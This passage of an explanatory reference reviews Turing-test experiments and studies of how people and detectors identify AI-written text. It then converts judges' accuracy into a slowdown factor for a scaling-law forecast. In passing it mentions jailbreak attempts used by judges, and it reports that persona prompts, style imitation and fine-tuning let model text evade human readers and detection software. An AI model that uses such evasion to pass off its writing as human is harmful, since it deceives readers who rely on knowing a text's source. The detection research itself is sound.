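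ELIZA, a very simple program, still won almost a quarter of its games, which shows how insensitive the test is. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Some judges decided ELIZA was not an AI because it seemed too sarcastic or rude for a modern chatbot, not because it conversed well. They were comparing each witness with their idea of how an AI behaves, so a model told to be curt and use slang can seem more human to them.

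The same reasoning helps explain how GPT-4.5 could beat the people it was imitating. Jones and Bergen note that the human witnesses had no character to play and might have matched the model if they had also acted as an introverted 19-year-old. A win rate above 50% therefore means the judges saw a difference but misread it, so the model would fail a test of pure indistinguishability.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

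Temtsin and colleagues had criticized five-minute limits for discouraging judges from probing further. The five-minute data gave this objection some support, because judges were more accurate against Llama in longer games. Jones and Bergen therefore preregistered a replication in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. It involved 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

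GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models still pass with nearly three times as many messages. All the judges in the replication came from Prolific. Compared with the earlier Prolific group, Llama's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that the longer conversations helped the judges a little. Llama's overall win rate in the shorter games was also 56%, but that figure combines students with Prolific workers.

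Even so, judges given 15 minutes did not exceed 50% accuracy against either language model. The number of messages also had no effect on accuracy within the replication. GPT-5's result is harder to interpret because the model and the time limit changed at the same time.

### A newer model in Finnish

The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2, which Segersven and Henttonen tested in Finland in May 2026 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected it to fail because Finnish makes up little of models' training text and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in an earlier imitation game without computers.

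Each judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and then saw both answers at once. The judge picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, partly because each participant judged one game while answering questions in another. The software also prompted the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges in other tests could use.

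Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct and 16 were wrong, and the researchers counted 3 as undecided because the judges had given the lowest confidence rating. Verdicts on single rounds were also split about evenly, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about a third and two thirds. That range rules out anything like the Canterbury result, but not a modest ability to detect the machine.

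The most unusual part of the study is that Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. Its persona was a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, dodges some questions, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This was much like the persona Jones and Bergen used. Bergen had suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can behave like people but are less able to work out what that requires. GPT-5.2 did both, although it may have learned from published accounts of the earlier tests.

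### What the judges asked

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test, judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. They asked the kinds of questions Turing had imagined, about knowledge and reasoning, in only 12% of games. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human.

Popular questions were rarely useful. Judges did best with two approaches that few of them tried: saying something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, and attempting a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Asking about the weather was one of the least effective approaches, as it had been in the 2023 public test. These are correlations, and skilled judges may have both chosen better questions and interpreted the answers better.

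Asking about human experiences has become a less effective way to identify AI. It was one of the most successful strategies in the 2023 test. In the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who used it were right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for logic and mathematics. By the three-party test, it was among the least successful strategies. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as love or the wind on one's face, so they can describe these experiences without having had them.

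When judges explained their verdicts, they mentioned writing style more than anything else. In Finland, judges in 23 rounds cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Segersven and Henttonen note that style had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games between people, because outsiders struggle with local speech. The judges still expected this of the model, which did not struggle. A slowdown factor cannot describe these judges, because they noticed a real difference but drew the opposite of the right conclusion from it.

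Judges in Finland did slightly better when they asked about the model's technical limits or about memories, tastes and feelings. Specialist knowledge may also help. Segersven had earlier taken part in a test among rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Barnett and Besiroglu had a trained expert in mind, so it matters whether judges improve with knowledge or practice, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen found that accuracy rose with the number of games played. It also rose with knowledge of language models, mostly because people with no knowledge did worse. In 2024, self-reported knowledge made no difference, and neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in the three-party tests. But none of these studies trained the judges or paid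 them for correct answers, so they are weak evidence about what a practiced expert could do.

### How much text the judges read

The exposure length, the number of tokens of a witness's text that the judge reads, has to be estimated because the published articles report minutes and messages, not tokens. Jones and Bergen have released the transcripts of the three-party tests, which would allow an exact count for those tests.

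The five-minute three-party test had 8 messages per conversation, about 4 of them from the witness. The persona prompt in the Jones and Bergen preprint asked for replies of fewer than five words. If the model obeyed, four replies contained fewer than 20 words (about 27 tokens). If its replies were twice as long as instructed, the judge read about 55 tokens. Without the persona, the only firm limit was 300 characters per message, so four replies could have reached about 270 tokens. The persona prompt may therefore have helped the models both by changing their style and by giving judges less to read.

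The same reasoning gives 75 to 150 tokens for the 15-minute games, in which the witness sent about 11 messages. In the preregistered two-party test, the model was prompted to keep most messages under 30 characters. With four or five replies, that comes to about 30 tokens, or 60 if the model wrote twice as much. The typing delay of about 0.3 seconds per character limited the model to 1,000 characters in five minutes, which is about 220 tokens.

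Jones and Bergen report an average of 9 messages and 323 words per game for the 2023 public test. The word count looks too high. An average game lasted 3 minutes and 15 seconds, so two people taking turns would have had to type about 100 words a minute without stopping to read. The typing delay makes the count even less plausible, because the model alone would have needed about four minutes to send half of those words. If the figure is 323 characters instead, each message averaged 36 characters, which fits both the delay and the prompt. The judge would then have read about 35 tokens from the witness, rather than the 215 implied by the published figure.

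The other estimates are less reliable. In "Human or Not?", a minute of typing at an ordinary 40 words per minute produces about 50 tokens. If the replies at Canterbury came as often as in the 15-minute test and averaged two short sentences, the judges there read about 300 tokens. In the Finnish test, the median game had five rounds, and the one published answer from the model is 32 words long in English translation. Five answers of that length would total about 200 tokens.

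In the table below, the last two columns are separate measurements for the two-party tests. In the three-party tests, the two columns describe the same verdicts and add up to 100%, except in Finland, where some judges were undecided.

| Test | Model and prompt | Games | Model's text read (tokens, estimated) | Judges took the model for human | Judges took the person for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
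| "Human or Not?", two-party, 2 min | Several, persona | Over 1.5 million players | 50 | 40% | 73% |
| Public test, two-party, 5 min | GPT-4, best prompt | 855 | 35 | 50% | 66% |
| Preregistered test, two-party, 5 min | GPT-4, persona | 100 | 30–60 | 54% | 67% |
| Preregistered test, two-party, 5 min | GPT-3.5, persona | 101 | 30–60 | 50% | 67% |
| Student replication, two-party, 5 min | GPT-4o, persona | Not stated | 30–60 | 77% | 71% |
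| Canterbury, three-party, no limit | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | 37 | 300 | 3% | 97% |
| Three-party, 5 min | GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 25–55 | 73% | 27% |
| Three-party, 5 min | Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 247 | 25–55 | 56% | 44% |
| Three-party, 5 min | GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | Up to 270 | 36% | 64% |
| Three-party, 5 min | Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 123 | Up to 270 | 38% | 62% |
| Three-party, 5 min | GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | Up to 270 | 21% | 79% |
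| Three-party, 15 min | GPT-5, persona | 150 | 75–150 | 59% | 41% |
| Three-party, 15 min | Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 151 | 75–150 | 56% | 44% |
| Finnish, three-party, no limit | GPT-5.2, prompt by the model | 36 | 200 | 44% | 47% |

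## How well people and software identify AI-written passages

Detection studies resemble Liu's simplified Turing test more closely than chats do, because the judge only reads. The length of the text is also known more often, and it tends to be greater. The passages below run from about 40 to 1,300 tokens, while a judge in a five-minute game probably read fewer than 60 tokens from a model playing a persona. The longest passages exceed both lengths predicted for a GPT-4-scale model, which are 130 tokens at a slowdown of 10 and 690 tokens at a slowdown of 53.

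Ordinary readers mostly score between 50% and 65% when identifying AI-written passages. People who regularly work with AI text score about 90%, and the best software makes almost no mistakes on text from a chatbot given a plain prompt.

### Ordinary readers

The early studies used small models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, tested readers on 200-word news articles. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) describes a much larger study, of self-descriptions from online profiles. In its three main experiments, 4,000 Americans read profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people looking for a date. Half the profiles were real, and the rest came from models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of similar profiles. They used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters for the Airbnb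 profiles and a GPT-3 with 13 billion for the others. The Airbnb profiles were 30 to 60 words, or 40 to 80 tokens, and the freelancers' were 60 to 90 words.

Readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a profile 50% to 52% of the time, and offering some of them a bonus for good scores made no difference. They agreed with one another more than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. They took grammatical errors, long words and rare phrases as signs of a machine, but all three were more common in the human profiles. The profiles did contain usable evidence: a separate group, who didn't have to guess the author, marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on their marks identified the source 59% of the time. Readers in the main experiments noticed some of this evidence too, but false clues seem to have offset its benefit.

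A similar mistake pushed poetry readers' accuracy below chance. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, collected 16,340 judgments from people who were not poetry experts. According to Smithsonian magazine, each person read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in that poet's style. Accuracy was 46.6%. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from an AI. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, has a low opinion of ChatGPT's poetry, which is compatible with this explanation. Readers who misread a clue, as the Finnish judges misread colloquial style, should become less accurate when given more text.

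More recent work covers newer models, but its headline results should be interpreted with caution. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people through the website JudgeGPT. The machine fragments came from six models, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Participants rated each fragment on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and no model stood out. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the difference.

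The data support only a weaker conclusion. A machine wrote about 98% of the fragments, and the participants did not know this. If the judgments were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing. With so few, readers who would be right as much as 57% of the time on a balanced set could easily have produced this result. The published figures also conflict, since 1,054 people rating at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The paper doesn't give the length of the fragments, so its results can't be compared with the formula.

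*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) splits AI-written news by whether it was true. Readers recognized 58.6% of the false items as machine-written but 44.6% of the true ones, so they may have been judging partly by whether a story was believable.

In a better-balanced study, people identified AI text modestly better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people label 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. They were right about 59% of the time and slightly favoured the answer "human". Lancaster University's *Text editions*, a public online quiz about hotel reviews, had a mean score of 64.8% after 7,066 responses in July 2026. The quiz picks each set of 15 reviews at random, so the share of AI reviews varies. People also choose to take part, and many came from a newspaper feature on AI and language, so they were probably more interested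 in the question than most.

The Lancaster scores also show how much ordinary readers differ. If everyone had the same 64.8% chance of getting each review right, luck alone would give the scores out of 15 a variance of about 3.4. The actual variance was 5.0, which implies that people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Roughly one person in six would therefore be right more than 73% of the time in the long run.

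Accuracy also varies between passages. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, a panel of lay readers judged replies to descriptions of people in therapy, correctly attributing 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's. Their accuracy on the therapists' replies ranged from 39% for one description to 78% for another. An average close to chance can therefore combine passages that most readers identify correctly with others that most get wrong.

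### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted an expert to do the judging, but in several studies professional knowledge of the subject didn't help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of people trying to recognize AI content, 17 of which did not show with confidence that people beat chance. In one of the 30, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists reading mental-health advice could not tell experts' answers from a machine's. In another, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Four reviewers did better in an older study, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, identifying 68% of the abstracts from an early ChatGPT and 86% of the real ones.

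Experience with AI writing makes a much bigger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to label nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, for which the language model was GPT-4o, these four labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is no better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

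A fifth freelancer, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect at spotting it. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well too. On the same 60 articles, the five frequent users caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The group was small, but the researchers chose four of the five for their experience rather than their scores, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

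The five readers then judged 240 more articles. These came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, and OpenAI's o1-pro, which was given ordinary instructions for some articles and told to hide the usual signs of AI writing in others. Over all 300 articles, the readers' individual error rates were 4%, 4%, 5%, 12% and 21%, while their majority vote was wrong on one article.

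If the five readers had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been wrong on one or two articles, so their errors seem to have had little in common. Their explanations support this. One reader looked for names typical of AI text (about two-thirds of the GPT-4o articles contained an Emily or a Sarah), another checked whether quotations sounded natural, and another considered how the article flowed. In terms of the attending fraction, each reader used a different part of the available evidence, and the five together used far more of it than any one of them.

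The reader with the 21% error rate was 90% accurate on plain GPT-4o articles, 58% on o1-pro's and 48% on the o1-pro articles that were meant to look human. o1-pro used more contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a person. The genre and approximate length were the same, so a change in writing style was enough to make an accurate reader perform poorly.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 researchers and practitioners who worked on language models to find the upper limit of human ability to detect AI text. They judged nearly 9,000 examples across nine languages, each working in their native language. In most tests, they had to pick the human text from a pair containing one human and one machine text. Accuracy averaged 87.6% and ranged from about 50%, for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, to 100%, for Russian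 news. A student who compared 400 pairs of English peer reviews was right on 99.8% of them. Seeing two texts side by side makes the task easier, as it does in a three-party Turing test, so these scores can't be compared directly with the freelancers' scores.

One person judged Italian news from three models, with 300 examples for each. Accuracy was 88% for Anita, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Italian, 99.7% for a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, and 100% for GPT-4o. This runs against the Direct Approach, whose scaling law implies that the models with more compute should have been harder to identify. With only one judge, the order of the tests could explain the reversal, as could Anita's extra Italian training. Still, the result suggests that how developers fine-tune a model can affect detection more than a large difference in compute.

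These studies don't show whether the same reader would do better with more of the same text, because the kind of text changes along with the length in all of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on tweets to their shortness, as the formula would predict. But they also cite a study in which 203 online participants identified the source of social media comments 78% of the time and of news only 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 wrote the AI text in both cases. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people were right about 76% of survey answers and did worse on longer ones. That experiment had only ten pairs of answers, and typos and unfinished sentences made some of the human ones recognizable.

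### Practice and feedback

Short training has mostly had little effect on how well people identify AI text. In 2021, Clark and colleagues gave untrained readers detection guidelines, annotated examples or direct comparisons of human and GPT-3 text. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from chance to about 55%. In Jakesch and colleagues' study of freelancers' profiles, the half of readers who were told after each judgment whether they were right still scored only 51.2%. Kalashnikova and colleagues measured a negligible practice effect of 0.1% to 0.2%. On JudgeGPT, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, apparently because people got tired.

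Feedback made people significantly more accurate in a Czech experiment. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 native speakers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and told half of the participants after each pair whether they had chosen correctly. Those who got feedback also learned when to trust their own judgment. Participants without feedback made most of their errors when they felt most certain. Many had started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as expecting it to be stylistically rigid.

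The outcomes probably differed because GPT-4o has a recognizable style and the earlier models did not. Post-training gives a chatbot habits that recur across texts, so people who learn them from some texts can recognize them in others. Jakesch and colleagues used a GPT-3 model that had learned to write like thousands of different freelancers, so feedback on one profile helped little with the next. The Czech participants also saw a human text beside each machine text, which makes the differences easier to spot.

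Russell and colleagues gave their frequent users no training or feedback. These readers relied on long experience, and their explanations suggest that much of it consisted of knowing chatbots' habits. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Such knowledge may go out of date as the habits change. One of the five readers had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of words typical of AI. In the test with Claude's articles, this reader caught 80% of the AI texts, down from 97% with GPT-4o, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

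### Software as the judge

Detection software isn't subject to fatigue or memory lapses, and it can be trained on far more examples than a person will ever read. One of the two main kinds of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which is a rough version of what the ideal discriminator does with exact probabilities. The other is a classifier trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

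In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words (670 tokens). The human passages were 495 excerpts from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022, so none were written with a chatbot's help. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages. When the models were given only a short, plain instruction, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction.

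General-purpose models can now match these specialized tools. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single document and asked who had written it, with no web access or examples. On more than 36,000 documents averaging 751 words (about 1,000 tokens), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the latest version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts in English.

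Many of these documents were public, so some of them could have been in the models' training data. But on 200 stories that postdate the models' training, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Results for recent news are harder to interpret, because nobody knows for certain which articles a person wrote. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written.

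Language models have only recently become good at judging who wrote a passage. On a smaller sample that also included AI-edited human writing, accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. So far, the best models can still recognize one another's default writing. This doesn't contradict the Direct Approach, which concerns only a human judge, but it does show that passages of this length contain plenty of evidence that ordinary readers miss.

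Some software is less accurate. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that two detectors were 88% accurate on the texts that people had judged with 59% accuracy. On the 300 articles that Russell and colleagues used, Pangram was 98% accurate, but Binoculars, an open-source detector that measures how predictable text is, identified only two-thirds of the AI articles. On the survey answers that people judged with 76% accuracy, the detectors did no better than chance.

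### Style imitation

The near-perfect scores apply to models writing in their default style. Epoch AI also asked the three models to imitate each of the 99 authors, after showing them five passages by that author. Pangram then missed 10% of the AI passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, the genre that matters most for Epoch's bound, the detectors missed 25%, 24% and 29%, respectively. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations, although there were only 33.

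These figures somewhat understate the detectors' accuracy, because their makers tune them to avoid false accusations and Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. A detector that never flags human writing and misses a quarter of AI texts is still right 87% of the time on a balanced set, just short of the 90% that defines k-performance. Imitations in fiction, where scientists might expect personal style to matter most, were much easier to catch, and detectors missed only 1% to 5% of them.

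Fine-tuning a model on one author's books has a far larger effect. In an early example, philosophers fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works, then mixed his real answer to each of ten questions with four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, according to *ChatGPT in society*. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the experts had some ability to tell the difference.

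Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, applied the same idea to newer models and literary fiction. Writers from leading American creative-writing programs and several AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words (600 tokens) in the style of a well-known author. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions and examples, 3% of those from versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's complete works, and none of the human ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second.

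Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, showed readers one human and one AI excerpt and had them choose the better written, or the closer to the author's style, rather than guess who had written each. The 28 trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with the instructed models, so they must have noticed a difference. After the models were fine-tuned, the writers preferred the AI excerpt 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI in both cases. The writers' 62% preference means they still noticed a difference, so fine-tuning didn't make the texts indistinguishable. It removed or reversed the features that had counted against the AI text, much as a persona did for GPT-4.5 in the Turing tests.

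This fits poorly with the Direct Approach, because fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author and so added almost nothing to GPT-4o's training compute. The formula therefore assigns nearly the same k-performance to the model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still shrink D by lowering the model's loss on that particular author, but models that had more of an author's text to learn from did not win more comparisons. That result is easier to explain if fine-tuning mainly removes the chatbot's habits. In that case, detectors and practised readers have mostly been recognizing the results of post-training, not the reducible loss that the scaling law describes. Some evidence may still have remained in the text that Pangram failed to detect, since a classifier trained on fine-tuned writing might do much better.

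### The same text, different judges

The table lists results for passages of known length. To make them comparable, it gives accuracy as the average of the scores on human and AI texts, as if half the passages were AI-written.

| Study | Texts | Length (tokens) | Writer | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Airbnb profiles | 40–80 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Ordinary readers | 52% |
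| Jakesch and colleagues | Freelancer profiles | 80–120 | GPT-3 (13 billion), fine-tuned | Ordinary readers with feedback | 51% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles | Up to 1,300 | GPT-4o | Four people who rarely or never write with AI | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | Same articles | Up to 1,300 | GPT-4o | Five frequent users, average | 95% |
| Russell and colleagues | All 300 articles | Up to 1,300 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | Five frequent users, lowest to highest | 79–96% |
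| Russell and colleagues | All 300 articles | Up to 1,300 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | Majority of the five | 99.7% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, science | 670 | Three 2026 models, plain prompt | Three detectors | 98–100% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, science | 670 | Three 2026 models, imitating an author | Three detectors | 89–95% |
| Epoch AI | Science only | 670 | Three 2026 models, imitating an author | Three detectors | 85–88% |
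| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary excerpts | Up to 600 | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on one author | Pangram | 52% |
| Desai and colleagues | Many genres | 1,000 on average | Many models | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98–99% |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because both groups read the same 60 articles, so the divergence per token and the number of tokens were identical. The first group did no better than guessing, while the second was right 95% of the time. The slowdown factor has to account for the whole difference, so it must be many times larger for the first group, if it has a meaningful value for them at all.

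These results contradict Barnett and Besiroglu's assumption that the factor is the same for all human judges and all models. Readers differ widely from one another, and the frequent user's accuracy fell from 90% on one model to 48% on another. Epoch AI polled its staff about a single unknown number, but some of the range in their answers may reflect which judge each person had in mind.

For a bound on transformative AI, the relevant judge is someone who would notice the errors that matter in a scientific paper, and none of the groups above quite fits. The lecturers and therapists knew their subjects but weren't familiar with the patterns of AI writing. The frequent users recognized those patterns, but they judged articles that needed no special knowledge. They are probably the better stand-in, because the method calls for a trained judge and they come closest. However, they often identified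 AI text by overused words such as "crucial", and overusing a word doesn't make a model worse at science.

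## Converting judges' accuracy into a slowdown factor

A text of n tokens gives an ideal discriminator nD nats of evidence on average. If a human judge uses only m of those nats, the slowdown factor is s = nD/m. D comes from the scaling law and n from the exposure estimates. This section estimates m from judges' accuracy, because the experiments measured how often judges were right, not how much evidence they used. Apart from Liu's estimate, the conversions below are this reference's own calculations.

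### Liu's estimate

Liu used data from "Human or Not?", a two-minute online game. By Liu's count, each side sends 20 to 40 words in a typical chat, or 30 to 50 tokens, and players were right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu converted these percentages to odds of 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, or log odds of 0.41 and 0.85 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should get 0.14 nats per token, and dividing that by the players' rate gives a slowdown factor s between 5 and 14.

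Liu had to treat all the bots as GPT-4, but Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that they also used Jurassic-2, a model from their own company AI21 Labs, and models from Cohere. If those models had a larger D than GPT-4, players had more evidence available than Liu assumed, and s should be higher. How much text players read is less of a worry, because messages were limited to 100 characters and each side usually sent four or five, so few players can have read more than about 110 tokens from their partner. Converting a percentage of correct answers into an amount of evidence is the more serious difficulty.

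### Why a slower judge would still be right

Barnett and Besiroglu define a human judge with slowdown s as one whose log-odds are the ideal judge's divided by s, and Liu uses the same rule. Suppose that after 40 tokens the ideal judge's log-odds are 5.6 nats in favor of "machine", or about 270 to 1. A human judge with a slowdown of 10 then has log-odds of 0.56 nats, or 1.75 to 1. The human is only 64% confident, but both judges would answer "machine" if they had to decide at that point.

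This holds for every text and every value of s, because dividing a number by 10 or 53 doesn't change its sign. In a forced choice, a judge of this kind is therefore as accurate as the ideal judge, but less confident. Under the approximation derived below, an ideal judge of GPT-4 would be right about 95% of the time after 40 tokens. The players of "Human or Not?" should then also have scored 95%, rather than 68%, whatever the slowdown factor.

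The model in which judges notice only a fraction of the tokens doesn't have this problem. A judge who notices one token in ten may happen to notice the ones that point the wrong way, and so answer wrongly. Barnett and Besiroglu say that the two models make identical predictions "in expectation", which is true of the average tally but not of its spread. Dividing the tally by s shrinks the signal and the noise equally, whereas missing most of the tokens shrinks the signal by a factor of s and the noise only by the square root of s. When judges could choose when to stop, the choice between the two models changed the required length by only a quarter. When the experimenter fixes the length and demands an answer, s affects accuracy only in the model where judges miss tokens.

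Real judges don't look like the underconfident kind either. In Jones and Bergen's preregistered two-party test of 2024, the judges who mistook GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average. A judge who only underweighted the evidence would rarely make that mistake, and would be close to 50% confident when making it. So the attending fraction is the version to use, and from here on s means its reciprocal.

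### From accuracy to nats

After many tokens, the judge's tally combines many small pieces of evidence, so it roughly follows a bell curve, with average m when the partner is human and −m when the partner is a machine. If the judge weighs the noticed evidence correctly, a tally of x means odds of e^x to 1 that the partner is human, which requires both curves to have a variance of 2m.

In a two-party test, the judge is right when the tally falls on the correct side of zero. In a three-party test, the judge compares two tallies, whose difference has an average of 2m and a variance of 4m. This gives

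two-party accuracy = Φ(√(m/2))

three-party accuracy = Φ(√m)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and m is the evidence used from one partner. To go backwards, find the x for which Φ(x) equals the observed accuracy. Then m is 2x² in a two-party test and x² in a three-party test.

| Accuracy | Evidence used, two-party (nats) | Evidence used per witness, three-party (nats) |
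|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Near chance, the margin by which accuracy exceeds 50% grows with the square root of the evidence, so doubling that margin takes about four times as much evidence. A small error in a measured accuracy of 55% therefore causes a large error in the slowdown factor s.

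The table also shows that 90% accuracy in a two-party test takes 3.3 nats, compared with the 1.76 used in the Direct Approach. Wald's judge needs less because they can stop early on easy texts and use the saved tokens on hard ones, which a fixed time limit doesn't allow. Of the two values, s and 1.76, only s carries over from one kind of test to the other.

We can now rework Liu's case. At 0.14 nats per token, 40 tokens provide 5.6 nats. Players were right in 60% of games with bots, which corresponds to 0.13 nats and a slowdown factor s of about 44. They were right in 68% of all games, which corresponds to 0.44 nats and an s of about 13.

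Liu's figures are lower because reading 60% accuracy as odds of 6 to 4 counts all of the evidence as pointing the right way. If every game ended with evidence of exactly that strength, 0.41 nats, it would point the wrong way in four games out of ten, and the average would be only 0.08 nats. Ignoring the evidence that points the wrong way makes a large difference when accuracy is near chance, but it made little difference to Liu's formula for the ideal judge, which assumed odds of 10 to 1, because few tests end on the wrong side at those odds.

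### Using both error rates

Neither 44 nor 13 is quite right, because the percentages behind them don't correct for the players' bias toward answering "human". Players recognized 73% of humans but only 60% of bots, so the 60% understates how well they could tell bots from humans. The overall 68% depends on the share of partners who were bots, which the three percentages imply was about 38%.

Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating skill from bias, combines the two rates into one measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Each rate equals Φ(x) for some x, and d′ is the sum of the two x values. Here 73% gives 0.61 and 60% gives 0.25, so d′ is 0.87. The evidence used is d′²/2, or 0.375 nats, which makes s about 15.

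We can put a ceiling on s without assuming a bell curve, because a verdict can't contain more evidence than the text it is based on. Players said "human" to 73% of humans and 40% of bots, so a "human" verdict favors a human partner by 73 to 40, or 0.60 nats. A "bot" verdict favors a bot by 60 to 27, or 0.80 nats. Averaged over human partners, the verdicts carry 0.22 nats, so the players used at least that much evidence and s can't exceed 25. This ceiling still depends on the 40 tokens and on D. Using the refitted scaling law, which gives a D of 0.084, would lower every value of s in this section by 40%, and the 15 would become 9.

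Judges' bias toward one answer can hide their skill altogether. In the preregistered test, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, so they were right about it only 46% of the time. The same judges took real people for human in 67% of games, so they leaned toward the answer "human" in general. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never do better than 50% in such a test, and that a human accuracy below 50% shows a badly run experiment, but the 46% covers only the games with the machine. With both rates, d′ is 0.34 and the evidence used is 0.06 nats. For the estimated exposure of 30 to 60 tokens, s is between about 70 and 150.

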